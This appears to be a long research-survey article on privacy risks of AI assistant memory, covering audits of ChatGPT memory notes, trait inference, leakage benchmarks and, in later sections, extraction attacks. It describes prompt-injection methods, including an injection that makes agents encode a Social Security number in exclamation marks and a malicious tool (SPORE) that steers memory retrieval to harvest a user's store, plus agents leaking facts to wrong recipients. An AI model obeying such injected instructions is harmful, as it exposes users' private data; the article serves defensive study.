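Their examples do show assistants recording passing complaints as lasting facts, as happened with the reporter's lentils. In one, a person asks about a cough, and the note says that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough".

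### Wishes, fears and other people

In the smaller audit, 52 percent of the notes contain information about the user's state of mind. Dash and colleagues took seven categories from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel, and had GPT-4o label the notes with them. GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators 93 percent of the time, more often than it did on the legal labels.

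Most of the 52 percent is less intimate than it sounds. Nearly three-quarters of these notes record a "desire", a category that covers preferences and goals as well as deeper wishes. Emotions appear in 153 notes, about 7 percent of the whole set, but those can be very personal. One records that a user feels lonely despite having friends and family, and another that someone fears failure when making big career decisions.

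ChatGPT's notes can also show how much someone depends on it. Among the 577 people in Garimella's sample with at least three memories, GPT-5 classified 11 percent as relying on ChatGPT for medical advice, 13.5 percent as relying on it for financial advice, and 8 percent as dependent on it for mental-health support. A fraudster would find this useful because it suggests whose advice the person already follows.

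Garimella found identifying information about people other than the user in 703 notes, or 5.8 percent. These notes were spread across the files of 205 users, more than one in four. They include children's names and ages, spouses' employers, what colleagues think of the user, and how former partners behaved.

This partly confirms Werdmuller's suspicion that chatbots profile the people their users talk about. Each note is stored in the file of the user who wrote about that person, and nothing in the audit suggests that ChatGPT combines notes about one person from several users' files. But anyone who obtained many files could combine the notes by searching for the person's name. The people described don't know that the notes exist, and they may remember the events differently.

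### What the user said and what ChatGPT guessed

A note can repeat what someone wrote, summarise it, or add a new conclusion. Dash and colleagues describe 84 percent of memories as directly grounded in what users said. They calculated the share of each note's words that also appeared in the current conversation or in the user's earlier memories, and 84 percent is the average of those shares, not the proportion of notes that are accurate.

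Word overlap is a generous test because it counts ordinary words such as "wants" and "for". It also counts older notes as evidence for newer ones. If ChatGPT wrongly recorded that someone had a dog and later wrote "is looking for food for their dog", the first mistake would help to support the second. When each note was compared only with the message that triggered it, the average overlap was 47 percent.

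In a second test, GPT-4o compared each of ChatGPT's notes with the same material and rated how well the material supported it. It classified 77 percent as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logical inferences, and 9 percent as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of that 9 percent may have been based on files that users had uploaded but GPT-4o was not given.

Weakly supported notes often go only slightly beyond what the user said. A user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That is probably true, but the user could have been choosing music for a friend. The same kind of inference from a question about bankruptcy or HIV tests would matter much more. An inferred note looks exactly like one that records something the user said.

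### Newer systems and other assistants

Researchers may not be able to repeat these audits on ChatGPT's current memory. Zaman and Hoque report that, as far as they know, ChatGPT's data export no longer includes memory entries. They also found no separate memory field when they exported their own data from Claude and Gemini.

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) invented two users, each with 83 attributes ranging from a favourite food to a criminal record. In June and July 2026, a program posing as these users chatted with five assistants on free accounts. It mentioned the attributes while asking for help with everyday tasks and never asked the assistants to remember anything.

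The researchers then deleted the chats but left the memory in place, and asked the assistant for each attribute in turn. They counted an attribute as stored if the assistant repeated it correctly or showed it in a memory list. They had invented unusual details so that the assistant would be unlikely to guess them correctly.

ChatGPT had stored 81 percent of the attributes, Microsoft's Copilot 40 percent, Gemini 34 percent and Claude 31 percent. The fifth assistant was Replika, a companionship app. ChatGPT kept 91 percent of the health details and all the painful life events, such as divorce, bankruptcy and abortion. Claude kept the least overall but kept every financial attribute, such as income and credit score.

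Copilot's share also rose, to 65 percent, and Claude's to 47 percent, when the invented users pasted in a document or email that happened to contain a phrase like "remember this". Claude had previously stored none of the names, phone numbers and other identifiers, but now stored half of them. The assistants apparently treated words in the pasted text as instructions from the user.

Jarin and colleagues' 81 percent is the share of a person's disclosures that survives, while the donated files show what share of the notes is sensitive. Both findings can hold, because people mostly ask ChatGPT about work and recipes, and most notes are about those. When they do mention an abortion or a debt, ChatGPT seems quite likely to keep it.

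The tests used only two invented people, and few real users would share so many private facts in a dozen or so conversations. The tests also began around the time OpenAI announced its new architecture, so the ChatGPT result may mix old and new versions. The Claude result is out of date because Anthropic replaced that design in August.

### How three harmless notes identify one person

Garimella's three notes describe a senior data engineer at SAP who lives in Berlin and whose wife, Maria, is expecting their second child. Berlin has more than 3.5 million inhabitants, so the note about the city reveals very little on its own. If SAP had 2,000 senior data engineers worldwide and 40 of them lived in Berlin (both numbers are invented), the notes about city and job together would leave 40 candidates.

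Now suppose that one in 100 of these engineers has a wife called Maria, and that one in 50 is expecting a second child. If the two facts are unrelated, the number of other people who can be expected to match by chance is

39 × 1/100 × 1/50 ≈ 0.008

The chance that a second engineer fits all three notes is therefore below one percent, so anyone who finds a match has almost certainly found the user. Different guesses would not change the result much. If Maria were five times as common a name, the expected number of other matches would still be 0.04.

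The searcher also has to be able to check each fact. A professional networking site shows cities, employers and job titles, but the searcher might have to find a wife's name on a wedding page or in a relative's post. Without her name, 40 candidates remain. The note about Maria therefore lets the searcher identify the user, and it also identifies her and reveals that she is pregnant.

GPT-5 rated the risk of re-identification as medium for 83 percent of the 577 people with at least three notes, and as high for 13 people (2.3 percent). The high-risk files combined, for example, a name with an address or phone number, or a name with an employer, occupation and city. These ratings are a model's estimates, and Garimella did not test them by trying to find anyone.

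Someone who breaks into an account usually doesn't need to combine notes to identify its owner, because the account has the owner's name on it. Combining notes matters more when they are disclosed without a name, as when a company shares "anonymised" records or an injected instruction sends a few lines of memory to a stranger. Deleting names from the Berlin file would not have made the user harder to identify, because none of its three notes contains the user's name.

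### Traits the user never mentioned

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) distinguishes disclosure, which is what users say, from exposure, which is what a system can infer from it. Exposure builds up over a conversation, and users find it hard to predict.

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) measured how much personal information could be inferred from the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They used Llama 3.3 to remove every message in which users described themselves, such as one beginning "As a single mother". They then used the same model to predict each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages, and checked the predictions against recorded demographic data.

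They scored the guesses with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's guesses of "woman", say, that are right, and recall is the share of actual women it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For women, precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.50, which gives an F1 of about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect score. For men, F1 was 0.84. The overall F1 for gender, weighted by the number of people in each group, was 0.76.

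| Trait | Always guessing the commonest answer | Simpler statistical model | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

When the language model settled on the right country or gender, it typically did so within the first 5 percent of the person's messages. The country result is less surprising given that many Brazilians could be identified because they wrote in Portuguese. On age, the language model did barely better than the simpler one.

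The errors followed stereotypes. The model tended to classify people who asked technical questions as men and people who wrote fluent English as Americans. It misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, placed many Pakistanis and Nigerians in the United States or Britain, and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. An advertiser or insurer relying on such guesses would expose people who fit the stereotype and misjudge the rest. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better, though they might share some of its assumptions.

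Zaman and Garimella could compare ChatGPT histories with Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian donors. ChatGPT chats allowed the most accurate guesses of age, education and voting preference, while searches revealed more about religion and income. Chat logs therefore seem about as revealing as the records advertisers have used for years, though they reveal somewhat different things.

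Personality is harder to infer. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users and trained small language models to sort people into three levels on each of five standard traits. The best result was for extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44 percent higher than the baseline. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that accuracy reached 61 percent at most, improved with longer histories, and was poor for conscientiousness. These predictions are too unreliable for judging one person, but they could be accurate enough to influence the outcome of a campaign aimed at millions.

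An assistant can also infer more about a person by steering the conversation. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), the chatbot's personality estimates correlated only weakly with people's test results after ordinary requests for help, at 0.117 on average. The correlation rose to 0.443 when the chatbot was instructed to draw out revealing information.

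All of these tests used conversations, which are much longer than memory files. But a memory file often states the job, city or illness that a model would otherwise have to guess, so someone who stole one would need to infer less.

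## Whether assistants keep remembered facts out of the wrong places

The simplest way to restrict the use of Dana's sertraline note is to rely on the model to leave it out where it doesn't belong, such as in an email to a recruiter. Several research groups have measured how reliably models do this, mostly with invented users, because real memory files don't specify who should learn each fact.

### Messages to landlords, banks and employers

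*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues at Meta, 2025) uses ten invented adults with about 147 recorded facts each. A language model made up most of the facts around three events in the person's life, such as a promotion or a partner's infidelity, and spread them over areas such as health, money, housing and law. Each person also has about 46 errands, such as applying for a bank loan, each with a recipient, such as the loan officer. The model under test receives all the person's facts and an instruction to write the complete message to the recipient.

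To score a message, the researchers needed to label each fact as one to share or withhold for each errand, since a loan officer needs salary details that an emergency room doesn't. They had GPT-5 label the pairs of facts and errands while playing three characters drawn from surveys of attitudes to privacy: someone who distrusts organisations that ask for personal data, someone who weighs the benefits against the intrusion, and someone who is mostly unconcerned. GPT-5 judged each pair ten times in each role, and the researchers kept a label only when all the judgements agreed. On average, an errand had about 7 facts to share and 84 to withhold, and the other 56 or so did not count either way.

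This is lenient towards the models, because it penalises only disclosures that even the unconcerned character rejected. But GPT-5 played all three characters, so the labels are based on agreement between one model's answers, and real people might judge some disclosures differently.

The violation rate counts facts rather than messages. A fact counts as leaked if the model reveals it at least once to a recipient who shouldn't have it, in any errand and any of five attempts. Completeness is the average share of the necessary facts that the model includes.

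| Model | Facts that reached a wrong recipient | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

Qwen3's 69 percent is the share of facts that had reached at least one wrong recipient after about 46 errands, each attempted five times, not the share of messages that leaked something. But it leaves out hints and partial details, because the model that checked the messages counted a fact only if the message stated it in full.

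GPT-5 and Qwen3 produced some startling leaks even though nobody had attacked them or tried to trick them. Their messages disclosed a higher dose of blood-pressure medication to a university's financial aid office, the suspension of the applicant's nursing licence to a landlord, and the case number of a divorce to a benefits coordinator in human resources.

The model often chose the right topic but disclosed too much about it. When GPT-5 wrote to the financial aid office, it included 82 percent of the financial facts the office needed and 14 percent of the financial facts it should have withheld. A purpose label such as "finance" would have allowed both. To prevent this, labels would have to distinguish the income required on an application form from, for example, a bonus that an employer is withholding during an investigation.

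### How occasional slips add up

GPT-5 had leaked 0.1 percent of the facts after one errand. After 40 errands, it had leaked 9.6 percent with one attempt at each and 25.1 percent with five. All five attempts used the same prompt, so finding one draft clean gives a user little evidence about the next.

If a model reveals a certain fact with probability p each time it writes a message of a certain kind, and the messages are independent, the chance of at least one leak in n messages is

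1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 percent, this is about 5 percent after 5 messages, 33 percent after 40 and 87 percent after 200. An agent that sends five such emails a day would reach 200 in less than six weeks.

GPT-5's leaks were less random than this. If every fact had been equally likely to leak, five attempts would have raised the leak rate from 9.6 percent to about 40 percent. The actual figure of 25 percent suggests that the model leaked some facts repeatedly and withheld others fairly reliably. A developer could look for the facts that leak repeatedly in testing and keep them out of the context window.

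Mireshghallah and colleagues also describe a trade-off between privacy and usefulness. When they gave GPT-5 more cautious instructions, it leaked less but also left out more of what the recipient needed. The trade-off is much looser across models, and better models can leak less without leaving out more necessary facts. GPT-5 did better on both measures than o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama and Mistral. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models improved on both until the gains levelled off, and a version that reasons before answering leaked less than the version that doesn't, while including about as many necessary facts.

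One experiment gives some support to the view that assistants should store less. The researchers kept the number of facts needed for an errand constant and gradually added unnecessary ones. Leaks rose steadily while completeness stayed the same, so the extra memory brought only risk. But the researchers had deliberately added facts that were useless for that errand, and some would have been useful for a different one.

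### When the fact comes back to the user

Dana's interview chat went wrong without any third party being involved. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of failure, called cross-domain leakage, where a memory from one part of someone's life affects the answer to an unrelated question. The breakfast tip would probably count. Such answers often don't breach privacy, but testing for them shows whether a model can tell which memories are relevant to the task.

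The benchmark has 500 cases, each with a question and a memory of 4 to 16 notes. In 200 cases, the notes might lead to cross-domain leakage. In another 200, they contain a belief or self-description that might lead the model to agree with the user when it should answer objectively (sycophancy). The last 100 are controls, in which a good answer needs something from memory. A case in the first two groups counts as failed if any of three answers shows the fault being tested.

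Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53 percent for leakage and about 97 percent for sycophancy. On the control cases, the median model failed to fully use the relevant notes 16.5 percent of the time.

These rates are a poor guide to how often the faults occur in daily use, because the researchers looked for hard cases. Their search procedure varied the notes and questions, kept the combinations on which several models went wrong, and checked the best of them on other models. The rates are more useful for comparing models. GPT-5.2 leaked in 4 percent of the cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 18 percent, and a version of Qwen3 in 91 percent. But GPT-5.2 missed useful memories in 23 percent of the control cases, compared with 2 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Replacing the notes with those from another case, chosen at random, cut the failures to between a half and a twelfth of their original number,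 so the leaks mostly came from notes that seemed relevant to the question.

Pulipaka and colleagues then tried keeping irrelevant notes away from the model. They set a minimum cosine similarity, a measure of closeness in meaning, between a note and the question, and raised it from 0 to 0.6. Average leakage fell from 50 percent to zero, but failures to use a helpful note rose from 20 to 97 percent because almost no notes reached the model. Closeness in meaning is evidently a poor guide to whether a fact belongs in an answer. When a second model chose the notes instead, leakage fell to 31 percent and failures to use a helpful note rose from 19 to 27 percent.

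### Secrets that no single chat contains

Both benchmarks start from notes that already state the sensitive fact. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents MemJoin, a set of 288 cases where the fact emerges only when the assistant combines several chats. In one case, the first chat explains that a scheme with an innocuous name is a repayment plan for rent arrears, run at a certain neighbourhood centre. Two more chats tie the user's next payment to the scheme, and a fourth gives the date. Later the user asks for a message to a letting desk about moving a payment date, which the assistant can write without mentioning arrears.

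For each case, the researchers started with the secret and split it across four or five chats. They kept a case only if none of three checking models found the secret in any single chat and at least two found it in the full history. They then ran the chats through six memory systems, including Mem0 and MemGPT, which wrote their own notes and retrieved up to five of them for the final request. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the reply under a short instruction not to volunteer private facts the task didn't need.

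A case counted as disclosed if at least two of three replies linked the right person to the service, the place and the date. The disclosure rate ranged from 5.9 to 13.9 percent, depending on the memory system. It was 22.9 percent when the model received the full chats instead of notes, and zero when it received no history. When seven open models of up to 31 billion parameters wrote the replies, the rates ranged from 0.7 to 20.1 percent.

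Part of the apparent benefit of notes over full chats comes from forgetting. LangMem, which had the lowest disclosure rate, delivered all three pieces of information to the model in only 60 percent of its trials. Notes can also make a secret easier to state. In 15 of the 40 cases where the model disclosed the secret with A-Mem, it had kept the secret when it read the original chats, though some of this may be chance because each case had only three replies.

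Disclosure seems to depend more on the links between pieces of information than on the pieces themselves. When the researchers replaced the names and identifiers that linked one record to another, disclosure fell from 15.0 to 1.9 percent with MemGPT and from 16.4 to 7.7 percent with A-Mem. These figures cover only the 207 cases where the service, place and date all remained readable.

This is a harder problem for the restricted-use view than a model that discloses too much. The system gives each record a purpose label when it writes it, and at that point a date or the name of a payment scheme looks harmless. The record would get a label such as "payments" and pass every later check. The secret exists only once the records are in the context window together, much as the data engineer in Berlin became identifiable only when someone combined three ordinary notes.

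Yang and colleagues tested several remedies. A longer privacy instruction did almost nothing to reduce disclosure with A-Mem and roughly halved it with MemGPT. Masking personal values in the notes stopped disclosure completely, but the share of tasks completed with A-Mem fell from 20 to 5 percent. The best remedy was a second model that read each finished reply alongside a statement of what the task permitted, and removed anything the statement didn't allow. Disclosure fell to zero with A-Mem and 0.3 percent with MemGPT, with no loss in task completion. In a real product, someone would have to supply that statement for every task. The main model was also weak, as the low completion rates show, and larger commercial models might behave quite differently.

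### Newer models and agents

Results on more recent models vary widely by maker. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested computer-use agents that had to find what a task needed among the contents of other apps. The percentages here cover only runs in which the agent engaged with the task. Claude Opus 4.7 disclosed something forbidden in 9 to 13 percent of tests that depended on who the recipient was or how far the task extended, and in 33 percent of tests that displayed forbidden content close to permitted content. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in at least 94 percent of each kind of test. These agents read screens rather than stored notes, but Dana's dot would face the same choice about what to put in an email.

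*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues) found violation rates between 15.8 and 50.9 percent in simulated office work. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that even leading models have trouble leaving a user's stored preferences out of messages to other people when social or institutional norms make those preferences inappropriate.

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reran PersistBench on seven models in August and found average leakage of 56 percent when the memories were in a plain list. Sorting the memories under headings lowered this somewhat. The apparent lack of progress since February is weak evidence about newer models, because five of the seven had been in the original test. Developers have also released stronger models since the August test. The gap between Claude and Gemini suggests that training can greatly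 reduce leakage, so it would be rash to treat a high leak rate from 2025 as permanent.

A firmer approach is to take the decision about what to disclose away from the model that writes the message. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, argue that an agent given a task will use whatever helps, and that many agents may use one person's memory, so its safety would depend on whichever agent protects it least. They want the memory system to decide what to release and to treat every agent as untrusted. In their experiments, rules on what the system could recall reduced inappropriate disclosure but also made the assistant less helpful.

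### Training that makes a model less discreet

Companies usually adapt a model to their business by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) found that this can make a model more likely to share private information inappropriately, even if the examples contain no privacy violations.

Researchers wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally effective replies. In one reply the assistant looks through the user's emails and files without asking, and in the other it asks first. They trained copies of six models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on each type of reply, then tested them on other subjects. One test was PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios in which an agent must decide whether sharing something is appropriate.

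Models fine-tuned to take information without asking lost an average of 70 percent of their accuracy on PrivacyLens. At that rate, a model that had chosen correctly in 90 of 100 scenarios would fall to 27. The loss was 15 percent on CIMemories, which more closely resembles a stored profile. Models fine-tuned to ask first lost less than 1.5 percent, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

Training a model to use files without permission unsurprisingly makes it use them more freely elsewhere, but the results with existing datasets are more surprising. Two smaller OpenAI models lost 20 to 24 percent of their PrivacyLens accuracy after training on sympathetic conversations about feelings, and 17 to 19 percent after training on customer-support chats. Training on computer code that prints out its internal variables lowered their accuracy about as much, while school mathematics had no measurable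 effect. In the models trained on feelings and customer support, scores on a standard test of harmful behaviour changed by no more than 2 percent, so a company that ran only the usual safety checks would not have noticed the lost accuracy.

The damage is partly avoidable. When the researchers removed the 10 percent of sympathetic conversations that most pushed the model away from discretion, GPT-4o mini's loss shrank from 24 to 15 percent. All six models are now old, and the researchers tested only the most common method of fine-tuning. Still, the finding means that a model's benchmark result may not hold for a customer-service bot built from it.

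### Traces in messages that disclose nothing

All the tests so far look for a fact in the text of a message. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a message can reveal a remembered fact that it never mentions. Everything in a model's context window can affect each word it generates, so a stored note about a pregnancy could slightly change the length, tone or choice of details in an email about something else.

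Suppose an assistant is told to keep the code 42 secret, and someone asks it for lists of random two-digit numbers. It will tend to avoid 42, and over many lists the gap becomes visible. From such lists, the researchers recovered two-digit codes perfectly from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82 percent of four-digit codes from Opus, although every model had refused to reveal its code when asked directly. Stricter secrecy instructions could make the leak worse. The researchers' program guessed Opus's digits no better than chance when the instruction was one line long, but got 64 percent of them right when it was a long, stern policy.

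The traces also appear in text other than digits. In another test, the researchers hid a single digit in the context, gave Opus requests that real chatbot users had written, and deleted every digit from its replies. A program that compared the meaning of the remaining text still identified the hidden digit 61 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

For user memories, the experiment is a guessing game. A challenger fills a model's context window with a random selection of one person's memories. The attacker chooses one of the allowed tasks, such as explaining a change in productivity to a review committee, and sees only the finished message, as any recipient would. The attacker can do this several times before guessing whether a particular memory was in the selection.

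The attacker prepares by practising on the same public model. For each memory of interest, the attacker writes some contexts that include it and others that don't, so the right answer is always known, and collects the messages that the model produces. Write b = 1 if the memory is present and b = 0 if it is absent, p₁ to pₖ for the tasks, and r₁ to rₖ for the messages received. The practice runs give an estimate of P(r | p, b), the probability of message r given task p and answer b. The best guess is the value of b that makes this product larger:

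P(r₁ | p₁, b) × P(r₂ | p₂, b) × … × P(rₖ | pₖ, b)

Nobody can list the probability of every possible email, so the researchers trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, as the decoder to tell the two groups of messages apart. They tested it on Claude Opus 4.6 with 15 memories from one CIMemories profile, and compared it with a judge, another language model that reads the message and looks for a statement of the memory.

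The decoder had an advantage of 0.319 and the judge 0.058, where advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is how often the reader says the memory is present when it is, and the false-positive rate is how often the reader says so when the memory is absent. Random guessing gives an advantage of 0 and perfect reading gives 1.

In one email to a review committee, Opus wrote that an inheritance dispute had required four days of leave, and both the judge and the decoder detected the memory about the leave. Only the decoder reported another memory in the context, that the user had read two books about adoption, which the email never mentions. This single detection is weak evidence because the decoder also raises many false alarms, but it illustrates how the judge is bound to miss memories that don't appear in the text.

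### How much one message gives away

The decoder's true-positive rate was 0.638, so an advantage of 0.319 implies a false-positive rate of 0.319 as well. Suppose that 5 percent of people have a certain illness, and that the assistant of everyone who has it keeps a note of it in the context window. The attacker reads one message from each of 1,000 people. Of the 50 who are ill, the decoder flags about 32. Of the 950 who are not, it flags about 303. The probability that a flagged person is ill is

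(0.05 × 0.638) / (0.05 × 0.638 + 0.95 × 0.319) = 0.0319 / 0.3350 ≈ 0.095

One positive reading raises the estimated chance that a person has the illness from 5 percent to about 9.5 percent, so the flagged person is still very probably healthy. That is useless to a blackmailer but might be enough for an advertiser, because the illness is nearly twice as common among flagged people as in the whole population.

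At a stricter setting that matches the judge's false-positive rate of 2.4 percent, the decoder catches 14 percent of the memories, compared with the judge's 8.2 percent.

| Reader | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | A 5% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, usual setting | 0.638 | 0.319 | 9.5% |
| Decoder, strict setting | 0.140 | 0.024 | 23.5% |
| Judge that reads the text | 0.082 | 0.024 | 15.2% |

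The large gap in advantage is therefore a little misleading. The decoder leads because it flags far more people, and a positive result from it at its usual setting is weaker evidence than one from the judge. At equal false-positive rates, the decoder finds 1.7 times as many memories as the judge, a real but modest improvement.

Combining many messages from the same person could make the estimate more reliable. Each positive reading doubles the odds that the person is ill, and each negative one roughly halves them. Over 20 messages, the decoder would flag about 13 from someone who is ill and about six from someone healthy. If the readings were independent, the estimated probability of illness would rise from 5 to about 84 percent for the ill person and fall below a tenth of a percent for the healthy one.

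Readings of one person's messages are unlikely to be independent, though. If the decoder mistakes something else in Dana's profile for a sign of illness, it will probably make the same mistake with every email her assistant writes, so 20 messages will reveal little more than one. The true figure for 20 messages must be between 9.5 and 84 percent, but nobody seems to have measured it.

The study's assumptions also favour the attacker. The attacker has to know or guess which model the victim uses, although decoders for the number test worked partly across models. The attacker must also be able to query that model freely, and must choose in advance which memory to look for. The most important limitation is that the memory test used one invented person and one model. The decoder was trained and tested on the same profile, and it might do much worse on a person whose other memories were not in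 its training data. The 5 percent calculation extrapolates from one profile to a whole population, so it is an illustration of scale rather than a forecast.

The experiment may also exaggerate the influence of memory. Its instructions came from CIMemories, whose standard prompt tells the model to consider the user's memories when constructing a response. The traces might be fainter in a product that told its model to ignore irrelevant memories. It would be risky to rely on this, though, because a stricter instruction often produced a clearer signal in the number tests. A record that never enters the context window leaves no trace in the reply, which is a good reason to enforce restrictions at retrieval.

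An attacker who can plant an instruction doesn't have to rely on accidental traces. Fairoze and colleagues gave a personal agent a file containing an invented US Social Security number, then used a prompt injection to make the agent signal each digit through the number of exclamation marks in its reply. They recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model had revealed the number when asked directly. Under the injection, Claude nearly always wrote the number in plain text as well, where a filter scanning for it could have caught it, but Gemini never did.

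## Extraction attacks measured in research systems

The traces that Fairoze and colleagues measured reveal one fact at a time. An extraction attack targets the whole store by making the application retrieve and pass on record after record. Providers rely heavily on memory isolation to prevent this. Isolation works well against attackers who query an assistant from their own accounts, but it protects much less against those who supply an email or tool output that the victim's assistant reads.

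### Attacks on a store that users share

Some agents keep every user's past requests in one store and use them as examples when handling new requests. An attacker needs only an ordinary account to target this store. Each attacking query includes words on some topic, which cause the agent to retrieve related records, and an instruction that gets the model to disclose them.

MEXTRA, an attack from 2025, requires only that the attacker can send queries and read the answers. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares it with RAG-Thief and IKEA, two attacks designed for document collections. MEXTRA uses a language model to write short queries on varied topics in advance, and doesn't use the answers to choose the next query. In RAG-Thief, a small model guesses what text might come before and after each recovered passage, and those guesses become the next queries. IKEA picks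 out key concepts from earlier answers and changes them enough to reach new records while staying within the subjects the store covers.

A simple model shows how the yield depends on the number of queries. Suppose a store has m records, each query returns k of them, and every record is equally likely to come back each time. After n independent queries, the expected number of different records is

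m × (1 − (1 − k/m)ⁿ)

If each query returned three random records from a store of 200, an attacker would have about 73 different records after 30 queries, 156 after 100 and 190 after 200. Later queries mostly return records the attacker already has. Real attacks usually do worse, because queries with similar meanings keep returning the same few records. Knowing what the agent does should help, since an attacker who knows that a store contains medical questions can spread queries over symptoms and drugs instead of unrelated topics.

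*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes ADAM, a later attack that uses the answers it receives to estimate how the private records are distributed and adapt its queries. An ADAM attempt counts as successful if it recovers at least one new record, so a high success rate doesn't mean that the attack extracted most of the store. Thirty attempts that each found one new record would score 100 percent and still miss 85 percent of a 200-record store.

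An attacker may only need to confirm a guess rather than recover unknown text. *MRMMIA* (2026) tests whether an agent's memory contains a given statement, such as that a person is pregnant. Because the model might agree with a plausible statement from general knowledge, the attack combines the results of several probes.

Shared stores also leak without an attacker. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 763 past logins from all users into one store. For 84.7 percent of the apps the agents needed, a search returned another user's login, but the agents rarely acted on it. When the researchers left out the user's own login and presented someone else's as the user's record, seven agents used it in 80 to 94 percent of runs. Naming the owner beside each login cut misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1.

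*PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several people working together, found that adding a memory with private and shared parts helped the agents complete more tasks but also exposed more information to the wrong user. The exposure rate rose from 15–28 percent to 36–50 percent, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy.

### What isolation prevents

Isolation adds an owner to the retrieval rule. If u is the user who is signed in, the system returns

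R(q, u) = the k records with the highest similarity(q, mᵢ), among those whose owner is u

The attacker can choose any query text q but cannot choose u, which comes from the login, so every query returns only what the attacker told the assistant. MEXTRA, RAG-Thief and IKEA therefore fail in their original form, and better search methods would not help them.

A provider can prevent memories from leaking between users by splitting the store by user, filtering records by owner, or checking who owns the records that a search returns. Lin and colleagues report that any one of these measures was enough in MemLeak, a set of experiments with synthetic users. Mem0, a widely used memory package, keeps all users' memories in the same physical databases and relies on filtering by owner.

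Filtering memory by owner works only if every record has the right owner. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a bug in how one memory system assigned owners to facts it extracted from users' messages. When a user called Alice wrote that she was meeting Mallory at three o'clock, the system stored the message under her name but saved the extracted fact with a blank owner, which the access rules treated as shared system memory. The developers caught the bug before it exposed any outside user and fixed it with one line of code. Background synthesis creates many derived records like that extracted fact.

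The servers that run the model can also leak information. To save computing, they may store intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another request begins with the same text, so the second reply starts sooner. If customers share this cache, an attacker can send a guessed text and learn from a fast reply that someone else recently sent it. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports recovering hidden information in up to 52.5 percent of cases where the prompt contained secrets. According to *Where the Savings Go* (2026), an attacker needs only a few ordinary accounts and no knowledge of other customers' traffic.

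These attacks recover prompts and don't query the memory store. They could in principle expose a memory summary once the application inserts it into the prompt, but the attacker would also have to guess all the text before it. Giving each customer a separate cache would prevent this but make the system somewhat slower.

### How a tool comes to see remembered facts

When an assistant uses an outside tool, it sends the tool a request containing details called parameters. If Dana asks her assistant to book a doctor's appointment, the assistant may retrieve the note about sertraline and mention the drug in the request. The search runs in Dana's account and returns her own record, so isolation works as intended, but the booking company still receives the information.

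Gao and colleagues asked whether a malicious tool could use this route to collect a whole memory store. In their scenario, a developer offers a useful tool, such as a weather service, through a public marketplace, and a user adds it to their assistant. The developer controls the server behind the tool, so they can change the tool's replies at any time without changing anything on the user's side.

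The tool's reply enters the context window, so it can carry a prompt injection. The agents that Gao and colleagues studied also use the reply as the text for their next memory search. An attacker can therefore influence both which records the agent retrieves and what it does with them.

Older extraction methods do badly in this position. They put the topic and the instruction into the same text, and the instruction distorts the search. Suppose the embedding for "health" is (1, 0) and the one for "finance" is (0, 1), which gives them a similarity of 0. If the same instruction adds (1, 1) to both, they become (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a similarity of

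(2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (√5 × √5) = 0.8

The two searches now return many of the same records. Real embeddings do not combine by simple addition, but Gao and colleagues measured the same overlap. A second obstacle is that the tool can run only when the user has a reason to call it, and agent software commonly stops after 5 to 20 tool calls per request.

### How SPORE searches and resumes

SPORE, an attack by Gao and colleagues, separates the instruction from the topics. The tool supplies the instruction once, and it stays in the conversation, so the model keeps reading it. The tool's later replies contain only topic words, so the memory search depends only on those words.

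The tool then has to choose topics that bring back new records. Write aₜ for the topic in round t and R(aₜ) for the records it retrieves. The aim is to make the combined set

R(a₁) ∪ R(a₂) ∪ … ∪ R(aₙ)

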